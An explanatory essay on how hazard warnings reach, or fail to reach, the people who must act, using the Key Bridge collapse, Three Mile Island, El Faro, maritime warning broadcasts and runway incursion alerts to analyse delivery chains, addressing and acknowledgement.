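# Making hazard warnings reach everyone who will act on them

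## How a warning can be given and still miss the people in danger

A hazard warning is a message to someone whose next action or present position has become dangerous for a reason they may not know about. Ships, aircraft, hospitals and computer networks all have warning systems, and programs built on AI models increasingly have them too. Each system has to detect the hazard and then warn whoever must act. The second job, warning delivery, includes working out who needs the message, choosing how to reach them, wording it, and finding out whether it arrived.

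A warning can fail to reach the people in danger even when the hazard has been detected well. The collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024 is an unusually well-documented example. That night, seven men from a contractor, Brawner Builders, were repairing potholes on the bridge's four-lane highway, accompanied by an inspector working for the bridge's owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority (MDTA). MDTA police officers were at each end to slow traffic past the roadworks. Before work started, the inspector exchanged phone numbers with the officers and the road crew, and he was the only point of contact between them.

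Shortly before half past one, the Dali, a 984-foot containership heading out to sea with two harbour pilots aboard, lost electrical power. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, later reconstructed the next four minutes almost second by second. The times below come from its final report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025).

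| Time (a.m.) | Relative to the strike | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1:25:00 | 4 min 9 s before | The Dali loses power and steering about 3,200 feet from the bridge; the main engine stops eight seconds later |
| 1:25:59 | 3 min 10 s before | The senior pilot phones the pilots' dispatcher ashore and tells him to have the bridge shut |
| 1:26:44 | 2 min 25 s before | The dispatcher phones the MDTA duty officer |
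| 1:27:53 | 1 min 16 s before | The duty officer tells the officers at the bridge to stop traffic |
| 1:28:21 | 48 s before | The officers block the road at both ends |
| 1:29:09 | – | The ship hits Pier 17 |
| 1:29:15 | 6 s after | Span 18, with four work vehicles on it, begins to fall |
| 1:29:22 | 13 s after | Pier 17 collapses |

The pilot's message took 1 minute 54 seconds to reach the officers on the road. His call to the dispatcher lasted a few seconds, and the dispatcher asked only which bridge he meant. The dispatcher made his next call 35 seconds later. Under the pilots' association's protocol, he was supposed to contact the Coast Guard in an emergency, but while looking for that number he noticed the MDTA's, fell back on earlier training, and called the MDTA first. (The association changed the protocol immediately after the collapse, so dispatchers now call the MDTA first.) The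 call to the MDTA lasted 22 seconds, and the duty officer spoke to the officers at the bridge 47 seconds after it ended.

When the ship struck, no traffic was crossing. The NTSB reasonably concluded that the pilots, the dispatcher and the MDTA had prevented a greater loss of life by acting quickly. They were also lucky, because the police were there only for the roadworks and the bridge had no system of its own for warning or stopping motorists.

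Nobody told the eight people already on the deck.

### The workers' minute and a half

At about the time officers were closing the road, the duty officer asked about the maintenance crew. The NTSB could place this exchange only approximately because it has no timestamp. The officer at the north end answered that he would drive up and warn the crew once a colleague had arrived to take over his post, but the ship hit the bridge before he could do so. No officer phoned the inspector, although they had his number. The Banner (2025), a Baltimore news outlet, reported that investigators repeated this point at the NTSB's public board meeting.

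The NTSB traced this to the arrangements for communication. Brawner's contract required it to have some means of communicating with the police, and a mobile phone met that requirement. But nobody had set up a procedure for real-time communication between the officers and the people on the deck, so they had a possible way to reach each other but no agreement about when to use it. An officer who learns of a danger while blocking a highway with his car already has a lot to deal with. The investigators judged the informal exchange of phone numbers ineffective and suggested that a portable two-way radio might have been quicker.

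The inspector received no warning but escaped. He had been walking the bridge to check on drying cement and had just reached his vehicle on Span 22 when he heard what the NTSB's account calls a "crumbling thunder noise". He ran north, and Span 22 fell 19 seconds after the strike. The seven workers were on a break in their vehicles on Spans 18 and 20, and they fell into the river with the bridge. One escaped through an open window, and the other six died.

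The NTSB said the workers "may have had" enough time to escape if someone had phoned them, and its caution is justified. News reports of the board meeting cited 89 seconds, which is the time from the order to the officers until the pier collapsed. The ship hit 76 seconds after the order. The workers' vehicles all faced south beside a concrete barrier, and some were too large to turn round or were towing generators, so the crew would have had to drive past the pier that the ship was about to hit. The nearest surviving span, Span 16, was 1,694 feet from the vehicles on Span 18 and 2,928 feet from the furthest ones on Span 20, and the workers could not have known that it would hold.

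If the crew had heard the news at the same instant as the police, the vehicles would have needed to average about 13 and 22 miles per hour to cover those distances in 89 seconds. But the warning had to go through the inspector, who would have had to take one call and then make another. If each call had lasted 22 seconds, like the dispatcher's call to the MDTA, 45 seconds would have remained, and the vehicles would have had to average about 26 and 44 miles per hour from a standing start. The men on Span 18 would probably have escaped. It is much harder to be confident about the men on Span 20, particularly because they had to cross Span 18, which began to fall seven seconds before the pier did.

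The Banner reported that Kevin Mahoney, a lawyer for several of the victims' families, suggested the ship could have warned the men more directly by sounding its horn, which would have required no phone numbers. It is less clear whether men in parked vehicles beside a working port would have taken a ship's horn as an order to drive.

The NTSB's synopsis of its meeting of 18 November 2025 contains 25 findings, two of them about warning the people on the deck. In finding 18, the board concluded that if the inspector and the workers had been warned at about the same time as the police, the workers may have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that stayed up. In finding 19, it concluded that effective and immediate communication to evacuate a bridge in an emergency is critical to the safety of the people working on it. The board traced the collision to a loose signal wire in the ship's switchboard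 and listed the lack of such communication among the factors that contributed to the deaths. The MDTA blamed the collapse and the deaths entirely on the ship and on "gross negligence" by the companies that owned and ran it, The Banner reported. Even if the MDTA is right about who created the danger, that doesn't explain why the warning didn't reach the people on the bridge.

The NTSB then made two recommendations on this point. Recommendation H-25-31 asked the committee responsible for the American standard on roadway work zones to add "an effective and immediate means of emergency communications" for crews on bridges over navigable water, and to consider the presence of police directing traffic. Recommendation M-25-19 asked the Harbor Safety Committee National Steering Team, which supports port safety committees around the country, to tell those committees why pilots need a procedure for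 reaching help ashore, with emergency contact details immediately to hand. Both recommendations are sensible, but neither sets a time limit for the warning to arrive or asks anyone to confirm that the workers have received it.

The NTSB separately asked 20 bridge owners to consider systems that can warn and stop motorists as soon as someone identifies a threat. Texas already has a similar system on the Queen Isabella Causeway, part of which collapsed in 2001. If a fibre-optic cable running along the rebuilt bridge breaks, red lights flash. This helps drivers who have not yet reached the gap, but it would not have helped a crew parked on the span.

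### The delivery chain and its terms

This case illustrates most of the terms needed to discuss warnings. A *hazard* is a condition that makes a planned or current action dangerous, here a ship drifting towards a pier without propulsion. The *actor* is the person, vehicle or program that will take the dangerous action, or that must act to escape. The actors at the Key Bridge were the drivers about to go onto it and the eight people who needed to get off. A *monitor* detects hazards but does not itself take the action. For the road, the senior pilot was a monitor, though he also had a ship to handle. A *relay* is anyone or anything that must pass the warning on before the actor has it. The dispatcher, the duty officer and the officers at the bridge were relays, and the inspector would have been both a relay and an actor. The same terms apply to runway and midair collisions, where a controller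 may have to relay the warning to the pilot.

The *delivery chain* is the series of stages a warning goes through: detect, decide to warn, address, send, receive, understand, act. Every stage worked for the drivers, partly because a police car across the lanes is easy to understand, but the chain broke for the workers at the address stage. The pilot asked for the bridge to be shut, the dispatcher told the MDTA that all traffic had to stop, and the duty officer passed on a request to stop traffic. These messages all went through, but they were all about cars. The men on the deck came up only when the duty officer asked about them, and by then the officer who answered was thinking of a slow way to reach them and had a road to block.

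A warning path must be fast enough to fit within the *time budget*, the time between detection and the last moment at which the actor can still avoid harm. The end of the budget is easy to misjudge because it comes before the disaster by however long the escape takes. If the work vehicles could have averaged 30 miles per hour, the drive from Span 20 to Span 16 would have taken about 67 seconds, so the men on Span 20 had to be moving by about 1:28:15 to be clear when the pier collapsed. The officers finished closing the road at 1:28:21. On that assumption, the men's time budget had already run out, and the plan to drive out to them came too late.

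Three other terms describe remedies. An *acknowledgement* is a message from a recipient showing that the warning arrived, was understood or was acted on. Nobody that night was expecting one from the road crew, so the crew's silence alarmed no one. A *gate* is a check that stops an action unless the actor has current hazard information. A police car blocking a highway is similar but cruder, because it stops everyone. A *lease* is a permission to act that expires unless someone renews it. Permission to work on a bridge would be a lease if it expired every few minutes unless a control room renewed it.

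Software raises the same problems but needs some terms of its own. An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model (a model trained to produce text) chooses and carries out actions through tools. In a *tool call*, the model writes a structured request, such as one to run a command, send an email or change a database record, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text. The *context window* is the text available to the model when it produces its next step. An agent can miss a warning that sits in a log file or an unread inbox, because text outside the context window has no effect on that step. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that divides a task among other agents, called sub-agents, and collects their results, so it has to relay any warning that passes between them. *Prompt injection* is text that someone plants in material an agent reads so that the agent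 treats it as an instruction, and it could easily be disguised as a hazard warning. A *deployer* is an organisation that puts an AI system built by someone else to use.

### Why long chains lose warnings

Simple arithmetic suggests that the Key Bridge was not a freak case. Suppose a monitor has already detected a hazard, and each of the six remaining stages in the chain works 95% of the time, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The probability that all six work is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so a chain of fairly reliable stages loses roughly one warning in four. For the whole chain to work 99% of the time, each stage could fail only about once in 600 warnings.

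A warning is also more likely to miss someone when it has more recipients. If 20 people need a warning and each has a 99% chance of getting it, the probability that all of them get it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one warning in five misses somebody. Reaching all 20 people 99% of the time would require a failure rate of about one in 2,000 for each recipient. Delays also add up across the stages of a chain, so a warning can get through every stage and still arrive too late.

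Both calculations assume that failures are independent, so that a failure at one stage, or for one recipient, does not change the chance of another. Real failures often have a common cause, such as a dead phone network, an out-of-date contact list or one overloaded person. Without the assumption, the six-stage chain could succeed anywhere from 70% of the time (if no two failures coincide) to 95% (if they always do). For the 20 recipients, the range is 80% to 99%.

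Shared causes of failure can therefore raise the chance that everyone is warned, but they make the failures that do occur worse. When failures are independent, a failure usually misses only one person, and some of the other 19 may be close enough to shout. If all 20 depend on the same phone call, nobody is warned in the 1% of cases that go wrong. The road crew on the Key Bridge had this second problem, since its only link to the police was the inspector's phone.

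## Finding out who will act, and reaching those nobody can list

The Key Bridge warning was about traffic, and it did not reach the road crew. Drawing up a recipient list from the usual contacts risks the same result, because those contacts are usually offices. It is safer to list the actions that the hazard makes dangerous, then identify the people who can take them.

### From the dangerous action to the recipient

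When a ship is drifting towards a bridge, it is dangerous to drive onto the bridge, stay on it or sail under it. Staying on the bridge is the easiest of these to forget, because people can do it without deciding to.

For each action, the planner then asks who can take it now and who could take it before the hazard ends. For example, the road crew, the inspector and anyone whose car has broken down might stay on the deck, and a tug on its way to help might sail under it. Asking who could act later also identifies people not yet in danger, such as a relief crew due in twenty minutes.

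Contact lists usually include permanent staff but omit contractors, visitors, agency workers and anyone who arrived after the last update. To find these people, the planner needs records of who is present, such as work bookings, sign-in sheets, shift rotas and berth reservations. A directory of MDTA employees would not have included the Key Bridge crew, but any record of that night's roadworks should have led to them.

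Each recipient then needs a warning channel that works at the hour when the hazard might occur, and preferably a second one. If the warning goes to an office, the planner should find out who there will pass it on, and whether that person knows it is their job. Someone should also be responsible for the list, and there should be a rule for changing it. "Update the list whenever a new contractor starts" is a better rule than "review the list every year", because a contractor may start and finish work between reviews.

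Nobody will be able to name some of the people who will act on the warning, such as the drivers approaching the bridge. How to address the warning to them depends largely on how many there are and what they have in common.

### A list, an area or a broadcast

A sender can contact named recipients one by one, address everyone in an area, or broadcast to receivers that people must carry by law. NAVDAT, a digital radio system under development for shipping, combines all three. According to British Marine, the trade association for the UK boating industry, it can broadcast to all ships, broadcast only to an area or a group of ships, or send a message to a single vessel. The sender selects groups and single vessels by MMSI number, the nine-digit number that identifies a ship's radio.

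| | Named list | Everyone in an area | Open broadcast to mandatory receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender must know | Who each actor is, and a working address | Where the hazard is and where it is going | Almost nothing about the recipients |
| Main cost | Upkeep of the list, and time for each contact | A network that can pick out receivers by place, and needless alarms near the edge | A receiver for every actor, and many irrelevant messages to read |
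| How it goes out of date | People change jobs, shifts and numbers | The hazard moves, or people enter after the message has gone out | Warnings outlive their hazards, and newcomers have missed the earlier ones |
| Whom it misses | Anyone not on the list | People outside the area who are heading in | Anyone exempt from the duty, or whose receiver is off |

A named list lets the sender see who has not answered, but it also goes out of date the fastest. If 3% of the entries became wrong each month, a rate chosen for illustration, only 0.97¹², or about 69%, would still be right after a year without maintenance. Phoning everyone on a list is also slow. At 22 seconds a call, the length of the dispatcher's call to the MDTA, one person would need more than seven minutes to reach 20 people, even if everyone picked up immediately.

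A sender can warn people without knowing their names by addressing the message to an area, as phone alerts to a district do. The area has to include everywhere people could come to harm, including places the hazard will reach later. The sender also has to repeat the message for as long as the hazard lasts, or someone who drives in ten minutes after the alert will miss it. Actors can partly guard against this by registering an interest in an area before they enter it, as drone operators do when they subscribe to traffic information.

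Open broadcast requires the least work from the sender but the most from everyone else. The law must require people to carry a receiver, and they must keep reading messages that mostly concern other stretches of water. The sender also doesn't know who received the warning. Despite these serious drawbacks, there may be no better way to reach recipients who are numerous, mobile and answerable to many different governments.

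The methods work well together. For a bridge, it makes sense to have a direct line to the work crew and to use lights or barriers for drivers, since the owner can list only the crew. Warnings can miss people when an organisation uses one method and assumes that it reaches everybody.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

Sometimes a warning fails to reach recipients who are easy to list. For 18 months before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, engineers at the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), understood an important part of what could go wrong.

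In this kind of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressurizer keeps the pressure steady. Operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole system held, and they were instructed to cut back the pumps adding water if the level rose too far. The instruction looked ordinary, but it was dangerous if a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the PORV, stuck open. Steam and water then escaped through the valve, and the level in the pressurizer could rise while the reactor as a whole was losing water. An operator who trusted the level would turn down the emergency pumps just when the core needed them.

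This happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a B&W reactor. The PORV stuck open, the level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. The core was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only about 9% of full power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes.

On 1 November 1977, Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer, wrote a memo titled "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation". Bert Dunn, who was in charge of emergency core cooling at the company, said in a Nuclear Regulatory Commission deposition that he and Kelly had already discussed the concern behind it, which arose from the Davis-Besse event. So Kelly had identified both the dangerous action and the people who needed to hear about it.

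The memo went to colleagues, and Frank Walters of Nuclear Services replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing. Nuclear Services wrote the operating procedures and trained the operators, while Kelly worked in B&W's engineering department, according to Devanney's *A Little Background*, a secondary account by a writer on nuclear power. Dunn tried again in February 1978 with a much stronger memo. Devanney sees a turf war here. That may be so, but a sincere technical disagreement would also have delayed the guidance, since none would go out until the two departments agreed.

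No warning had gone out by March 1979, when a pilot-operated relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rise and cut back the emergency cooling pumps. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. The commission found that a senior B&W engineer's warning, written 13 months before the accident, "fell between the cracks" and could have prevented the accident if the company had heeded it. It also found that PORVs had stuck open nine times before at B&W plants, and that B&W had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its own training. The commission held that the NRC had disregarded earlier warnings as well.

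The Commission's view that a letter could have prevented the accident seems fair. The operators took the action Kelly and Dunn were worried about, and a short instruction not to cut the pumps because of the level alone would have addressed it directly. But the Commission also criticised the plant's written procedures for this kind of leak, so a letter filed away in an office might have changed little.

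B&W knew which utilities had bought its reactors. If it had asked who could take the dangerous action, it would have had a short list: every control-room shift at those plants, the people who trained them and the people who wrote their procedures. Instead, the engineers addressed their memos to managers who would never touch the pumps. With a full-power reactor at stake, B&W could have told its customers about the stuck valves while its departments were still arguing over how operators should respond.

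### How warnings reach ships at sea

A drifting container, an unlit buoy or a newly laid cable threatens any ship that passes, so no customer list could identify all the officers who need a warning. The ships may sail under any flag, and their crews change every few months. The international system for warning them, called maritime safety information, covers navigational warnings, weather warnings and forecasts, and search-and-rescue messages. It is probably the most developed broadcast warning system in any industry.

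Two international bodies set the rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the United Nations agency for shipping, and the International Hydrographic Organization (IHO) brings together the national offices that make sea charts. They divide the world's oceans into 21 areas called NAVAREAs, each with a coordinator in one country who issues warnings for the whole area. Within a NAVAREA, each coastal state can appoint a national coordinator for waters closer to shore. The IMO resolution on the service defines a coastal warning as one a national coordinator issues in a numbered series.

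A navigational warning starts with a report, perhaps from a ship that has just passed an unlit buoy. The coordinator checks it, decides which ships it concerns, writes a short text and gives it a number. The text then goes out by one of two routes, or both.

The first is NAVTEX, a radio text service for coastal waters with a range of a few hundred miles. IMO's *Draft NAVTEX Manual*, from 2010, describes a dedicated receiver that displays or prints messages automatically, so nobody has to be listening when they are sent. Neighbouring stations share one frequency by taking turns, typically with a ten-minute slot every four hours. The receiver records which messages it has printed cleanly and prints a repeat only if the earlier copy was garbled or never arrived. An officer can set the receiver to reject distant stations and some kinds of message, but cannot switch off navigational warnings,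 weather warnings or search-and-rescue messages from the selected stations.

The second route is by satellite, through SafetyNET and SafetyCast. The sender attaches an area to the message: a whole NAVAREA, a stretch of coast, or a circle or rectangle drawn around the hazard. The satellite sends the message to every terminal in view, and each terminal checks its ship's position and prints the message if the ship is inside the area. The sender therefore doesn't need a list of the ships there. A terminal that has gone many hours without a position prints all the area messages it receives. This is a sound choice because missing a relevant warning is worse than printing irrelevant ones that an officer can throw away.

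All this depends on ships having receivers. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires passenger ships, and cargo ships of at least 300 gross tonnage, to carry suitable ones on international voyages. Many yachts and fishing boats aren't covered, though plenty carry a receiver anyway. The treaty shifts much of the burden of getting warnings to the right ships from the coordinator to the shipowner, who must buy and maintain the receiver.

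Priority determines how long a warning may wait. On NAVTEX, a "vital" message goes out immediately, unless it would interfere with another transmission. An "important" one goes out in the next free gap on the frequency, and a "routine" one waits for the station's next scheduled slot, which may be up to four hours away. A ship doing 20 knots covers 80 nautical miles in that time, so routine priority suits a hazard only if the ships that might hit it are further away than that, or if the coordinator can accept that some of them will pass it before they hear the warning. On the satellite services, distress and urgency messages set off an alarm on the bridge that someone has to reset by hand.

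Repeat broadcasts reach ships whose receivers were off, out of range or jammed by static during the first transmission, and ships that arrived after it. They can't continue indefinitely, because old warnings would fill the airtime. Coordinators generally stop broadcasting a warning after six weeks, even if the hazard is still there.

### How a ship finds the warning it missed

Suppose a ship crosses a NAVAREA whose coordinator numbers warnings consecutively from the start of each year and addresses all of them to the whole area. On Monday the ship's terminal prints warning 41, about an unlit lighthouse. On Wednesday it prints warning 43, about a cable ship at work. The officer can tell from the gap that the ship has missed warning 42, and the coordinator does not need to know that the ship exists.

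The officer can now wait for warning 42 to be repeated or ask for its text. But the coordinator may have cancelled it, which the officer can't tell from the numbering alone. Coordinators therefore also issue a regular list of the warnings still in force, normally every week. The officer compares this list with the warnings the ship holds and gets the text of any that are missing. If this week's list is 38, 41, 42 and 43, the ship needs the text of 42, and also of 38 if it entered the area after 38 was sent. If 42 isn't on the list, the officer can ignore it.

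The list also shows that a warning is missing when no later one has arrived to reveal a gap in the numbers. If the ship fails to receive warning 44, the officer has an unbroken run up to 43 and can't tell that anything is missing until 45 arrives, which might take days. A weekly list limits that delay to about a week, provided the ship receives the list. A week is still far too long for a drifting mine, so urgent warnings also need quick repeats.

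A real list looks much the same. The Canadian Coast Guard's *NAVAREA XVII* (2025) bulletin of 11 April 2025, for part of the Arctic, lists ten warnings in force: eight from 2016 to 2024, and numbers 7 and 19 from 2025. Number 19 is the bulletin itself, which also cancels number 18. A ship that missed numbers 8 to 17 doesn't need to request them, because the list shows they are no longer in force.

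According to the same bulletin, warnings less than 42 days old go out by satellite, and mariners can get the full text of the rest from a website or by email. At least eight of the ten were too old to be broadcast. A ship entering the area that week would have learned their numbers from the broadcast but would have had to get the texts separately. Any broadcast that stops before the hazard has passed can miss newcomers, as coordinators have long known. IHO's *In-force Bulletins* (2012), a paper by the coordinator of NAVAREA I, reported significant progress in telling mariners how to get the text of warnings that were no longer transmitted after six weeks.

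### El Faro: the newest warning was on the bridge

The person who needs to act on a warning may not be at the receiver that picks it up. The US cargo ship El Faro sailed from Jacksonville, Florida, for Puerto Rico on 29 September 2015 and sank near the Bahamas on 1 October, close to the centre of Hurricane Joaquin. All 33 people aboard died. Searchers recovered the ship's voyage recorder from more than 15,000 feet of water, and its 26 hours of data and audio make it possible to trace each weather report aboard.

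The National Hurricane Center issued an advisory every six hours, which reached El Faro's bridge as text through a satellite terminal called Sat-C. The officers had to plot the coordinates by hand, but a commercial service, the Bon Voyage System (BVS), drew the storm on a map. According to the NTSB's *Sinking of US Cargo Vessel SS El Faro* (2017), crew members who were off duty for that voyage said the captain preferred BVS. Its maps used the same Hurricane Center data, usually about six hours later than Sat-C. According to a shorter NTSB account, the files went to the captain's email address, and nobody could see the new map until he had downloaded it.

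The captain left the bridge at about 8 p.m. on 30 September, and the recorder did not pick up his voice there again until about 4 a.m. the next day. The NTSB's account of the night follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:49 | The Hurricane Center announces that Joaquin has reached Category 3 |
| 22:53 | The advisory reaches the bridge by Sat-C |
| 23:02 | The BVS supplier emails the captain a file with storm data about 6 hours old |
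| 23:05 | The third mate phones the captain to say that the storm is moving towards their track |
| 23:13 | The third mate phones again, says they will be 22 miles from the centre at 04:00, and suggests going south; the captain does not agree |
| 01:20 | The second mate phones and suggests turning south at about 02:00; the ship keeps its course |
| 02:47 | The second mate tells the seaman on watch that they are "pretty much committed now" |
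| 04:45 | The captain downloads the 23:02 file |
| 04:47 | The next advisory reaches the bridge by Sat-C |
| 05:03 | The captain remarks on conflicting reports about where the storm's centre is |

The file had been in the captain's email for 5 hours 43 minutes. With the original lag, its storm position was about 12 hours old when he opened it. He compared it with the advisory that had just arrived by Sat-C and blamed the difference on the instruments, saying "you got five GPSs—you gonna get five different positions". The NTSB thought he most likely did not realise that the Sat-C advisory was more current. By the second mate's reckoning, the time to escape to the south had already run out two hours earlier.

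The NTSB wrote only that the captain "may have felt confident" partly because of the old data. The third mate had phoned him the main facts of the fresh forecast within 20 minutes of its arrival, including the distance from the centre and the wind speed, and he kept his course. The investigators considered several other explanations: he had expected from the start that the storm would turn north, he had survived severe storms before, and he was under schedule pressure, although they found no direct evidence that the company had pushed him. Any of these could have led him to discount a warning even on the newest possible map.

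The Coast Guard's separate inquiry put more weight on problems with the forecasts. Professional Mariner reported that the inquiry's board concluded that the Hurricane Center's forecasts had been inaccurate, that the officers did not know about the delay built into BVS, and that one BVS package had repeated an old storm track. According to the US Coast Guard report, Joaquin moved southwest, contrary to the forecasts. The NTSB nevertheless found that the ship was receiving enough information for the captain to choose a safe route. The two inquiries can both be right, because the track forecasts were poor but the 22:53 advisory was good enough for a junior officer to work out that the ship was heading for the storm.

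Delivery did fail in part, and the way the information was addressed helps explain how. The broadcast went to the bridge, where it reached whoever was on watch. The mates read it, plotted it and wanted to turn, but they could only pass it on to the captain, who alone could approve a change of course. The maps were addressed to him by name and went to an inbox that nobody else was checking, during hours when he was in his cabin. He therefore heard the newest information second-hand in a phone call, while the maps, his preferred format, gave him the oldest.

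Several fixes would have been easy. BVS could have supplied a current forecast on request, but El Faro never asked for one during the voyage, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate. A supplier that knows a customer's ship is close to a hurricane could send the update unasked, to the bridge as well as the captain. The NTSB also wanted ships to receive the Hurricane Center's intermediate advisories automatically. The Center issues these every three hours when storm watches or warnings are in force, but no rule required anyone to transmit them to ships.

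### S-124: warnings that a chart display can read

El Faro's officers had to plot the up-to-date text themselves, while a computer drew the older data for them. With S-124, a machine-readable format, the IHO is trying to remove the need to plot navigational warnings by hand. A traditional warning gives a position as text, but an S-124 warning contains the position or area as data, so a ship's electronic chart can draw the hazard without anyone copying out coordinates. S-124 would not have drawn Joaquin, because weather has a separate format, S-412, in the same S-100 family of standards.

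Marine Link's *Phase 1 of S-100 Implementation Complete* (2025) reported the operational release of S-124 in August 2025, along with S-128, a catalogue of nautical products. IHO's *Smart Navigation Moves Closer to Reality* explains that the catalogue lets a ship's system track which data services are current, available or missing. That could automate part of the check for missing items that an officer now does with a list of numbers.

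Hardly anyone can use S-124 yet. Shipowners have been allowed to fit S-100 chart displays since 1 January 2026, but The Nautical Institute's *New charting standards, routeing, and gyros* (2026), an account of an IMO meeting in June, says that reportedly none were on sale. The institute, a professional body for mariners, worried that crews were therefore getting no training or experience with them. The standards become compulsory only for displays fitted after 1 January 2029, so ships with older displays may sail without S-124 for years after that.

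The supply of warnings is also at an early stage. The Instituto Hidrográfico's *S-124* (2026) dataset provides Portugal's coastal and local warnings in version 2.0 of the format. The Canadian Coast Guard's *S-124 trial data set*, last updated in January 2026, carries a notice that nobody should treat it as operational or official. At a meeting in Lima in June, the IHO (2026) committee for regional coordination heard that the subcommittee in charge of navigational warnings had endorsed these targets:

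| Share issuing S-124 | NAVAREAs | Coastal and NAVTEX services |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | by 2028 | by 2029 |
| 70% | by 2030 | by 2031 |
| 100% | by 2032 | by 2033 |

Getting the data to the ship is the harder problem. An IHO (2023) paper identified coastal warnings as a likely difficulty, and an IHO (2024) paper on delivery options said that the protected maritime radio channels might lack the capacity, in which case the service would need new ones. The subcommittee now prefers, in principle, to provide S-124 "as a service" over an internet connection. IALA, the international organisation for lighthouses, buoys and other aids to navigation, describes sea trials of this approach in South Korea and Singapore. A ship looked up the available services in a registry, requested a summary of the data for its route, and received S-124 updates as they came out. The trials used 4G and 5G phone networks,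 so they are good evidence for coastal waters but much weaker evidence for the middle of an ocean.

Unlike broadcast, a service of this kind lets a ship fetch every warning on its route, however old, which solves the newcomer's problem. It also lets those ashore record which ships have collected which warnings. But it depends on a working connection and on the ship having asked, and broadcast does not. On El Faro, forecast updates that had to be requested went unused. Designers could reduce the risk by making the chart display subscribe automatically when the crew enters a route and show prominently when the connection has dropped.

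The subcommittee also discussed whether to stop issuing the lists of warnings in force, which might help the move to S-124, but could not agree. It should keep issuing them until ships have chart displays that can detect missing warnings automatically, because until then officers need the weekly list to find out that a warning never arrived.

NAVDAT might eventually carry the new format by broadcast. *Brief*, from the ship classification society ABS, says the system would transmit text, images and S-100 products. The IMO plans for NAVDAT to work alongside NAVTEX but has no fixed timeline for introducing it, according to WorldPorts' *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval*.

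## Warning the actor directly or through a controller

Once a monitor has identified who needs a warning, it can warn that person directly or through someone who directs them. In aviation, air traffic controllers watch the traffic and tell pilots what to do, and cockpit equipment can also alert pilots directly.

A controller can see both aircraft in a conflict, knows where each is meant to go, and can give them compatible instructions. A controller can also dismiss a false alarm before it distracts a crew. But the warning may be delayed if the controller is talking to someone else when the alarm sounds. A direct warning avoids that delay, but every aircraft needs equipment to receive it, and the pilot may get an instruction to do the opposite of what the controller has just said.

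Whether to warn the actor directly or through a controller depends largely on how much time there is to act. On El Faro, the mates' phone calls to the captain took a few minutes out of several hours, while on a runway, relaying a warning through a controller can use up all the time available.

### Eight to eleven seconds

A runway incursion happens when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, installed a system called AMASS to alert controllers to incursions. According to the NTSB's *Most Wanted Transportation Safety Improvements*, a list from about 2008, simulations based on real incursions showed that these alerts might come as little as 8 to 11 seconds before a potential collision. The controller then had to identify the problem, its location and the aircraft involved, and decide what to do,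 before starting to speak.

A near-collision at John F. Kennedy International Airport in New York gives an idea of how long it can take to relay a warning through a controller. On 13 January 2023, a Delta 737 was 20 seconds into its takeoff roll when an American Airlines 777, whose crew had taken a wrong turn, crossed the runway ahead of it without clearance. ASDE-X, a newer surveillance system, sounded an alert in the tower. Five seconds later the controller cancelled the takeoff, and the 737 braked from a top speed of 121 miles per hour, according to the NTSB (2024). The two aircraft had 308 people aboard and came within 1,400 feet of each other.

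The table subtracts the time each step takes from the 8 to 11 seconds. The controller's five seconds come from JFK, and the other times are assumptions for illustration.

| | Through the controller | Directly to the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Controller recognises the conflict and decides what to say | 5 s | – |
| Spoken warning | 3 s | 2 s |
| Pilot reacts | 2 s | 2 s |
| Left from 8 s | Nothing (2 s too late) | 4 s |
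| Left from 11 s | 1 s | 7 s |

The pilot has to get out of the way in the time left. At 121 miles per hour, an airliner covers about 54 metres every second. If it slowed by 3 metres per second every second, it would need about 18 seconds to stop, so a direct warning 11 seconds out would come too late for that. The warning would delay the airliner's arrival at the crossing point by about two and a half seconds, which might or might not be enough to avoid a collision.

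A taxiing aircraft is much easier to stop in time. At 20 knots and with the same braking, it could stop in about three and a half seconds, within the four seconds that a direct warning leaves in the worst case. But the warning has to arrive before the aircraft rolls onto the runway, because stopping halfway across could be worse than carrying on. Direct warnings are therefore most useful if they go to both crews, and the conflict still has to be detected early.

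### The recommendation for direct runway warnings

On 6 July 2000, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require a ground movement safety system at every airport with scheduled passenger service (A-00-66). The system was to prevent runway incursions and give "a direct warning capability to flight crews", and the FAA was to show by simulation or other means that the system would work.

The FAA mostly installed systems, such as ASDE-X, that warn the tower but not the cockpit. The NTSB's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Aviation Safety, Operations, and Innovation*, given in late 2023, reported that 43 of the roughly 450 airports with scheduled passenger service had ASDE-X or a similar system.

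The closest the FAA came to meeting A-00-66 was runway status lights, which are red lights set into the pavement. They come on automatically when it may be unsafe to enter or use a runway, so pilots get the warning without waiting for a controller. The FAA finished an evaluation at Dallas/Fort Worth in 2005, with promising results. In 2008 it planned to have the lights at 22 airports by 2011, but in 2024 it had them at 20. The NTSB told the Senate that the lights covered only one type of collision risk. They probably would not warn pilots if one aircraft was landing on a runway while another was taking off from it.

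The JFK incident is good evidence that a controller-only system can work. But nine months later, in Houston, a business jet began its takeoff without clearance and its wing struck the tail of another jet that had landed on an intersecting runway. Nobody was hurt. ASDE-X had correctly alerted the tower, and the controller had tried to stop the pilot, who told investigators he never heard the call. The warning failed at the receive stage, which a cockpit alert would have bypassed.

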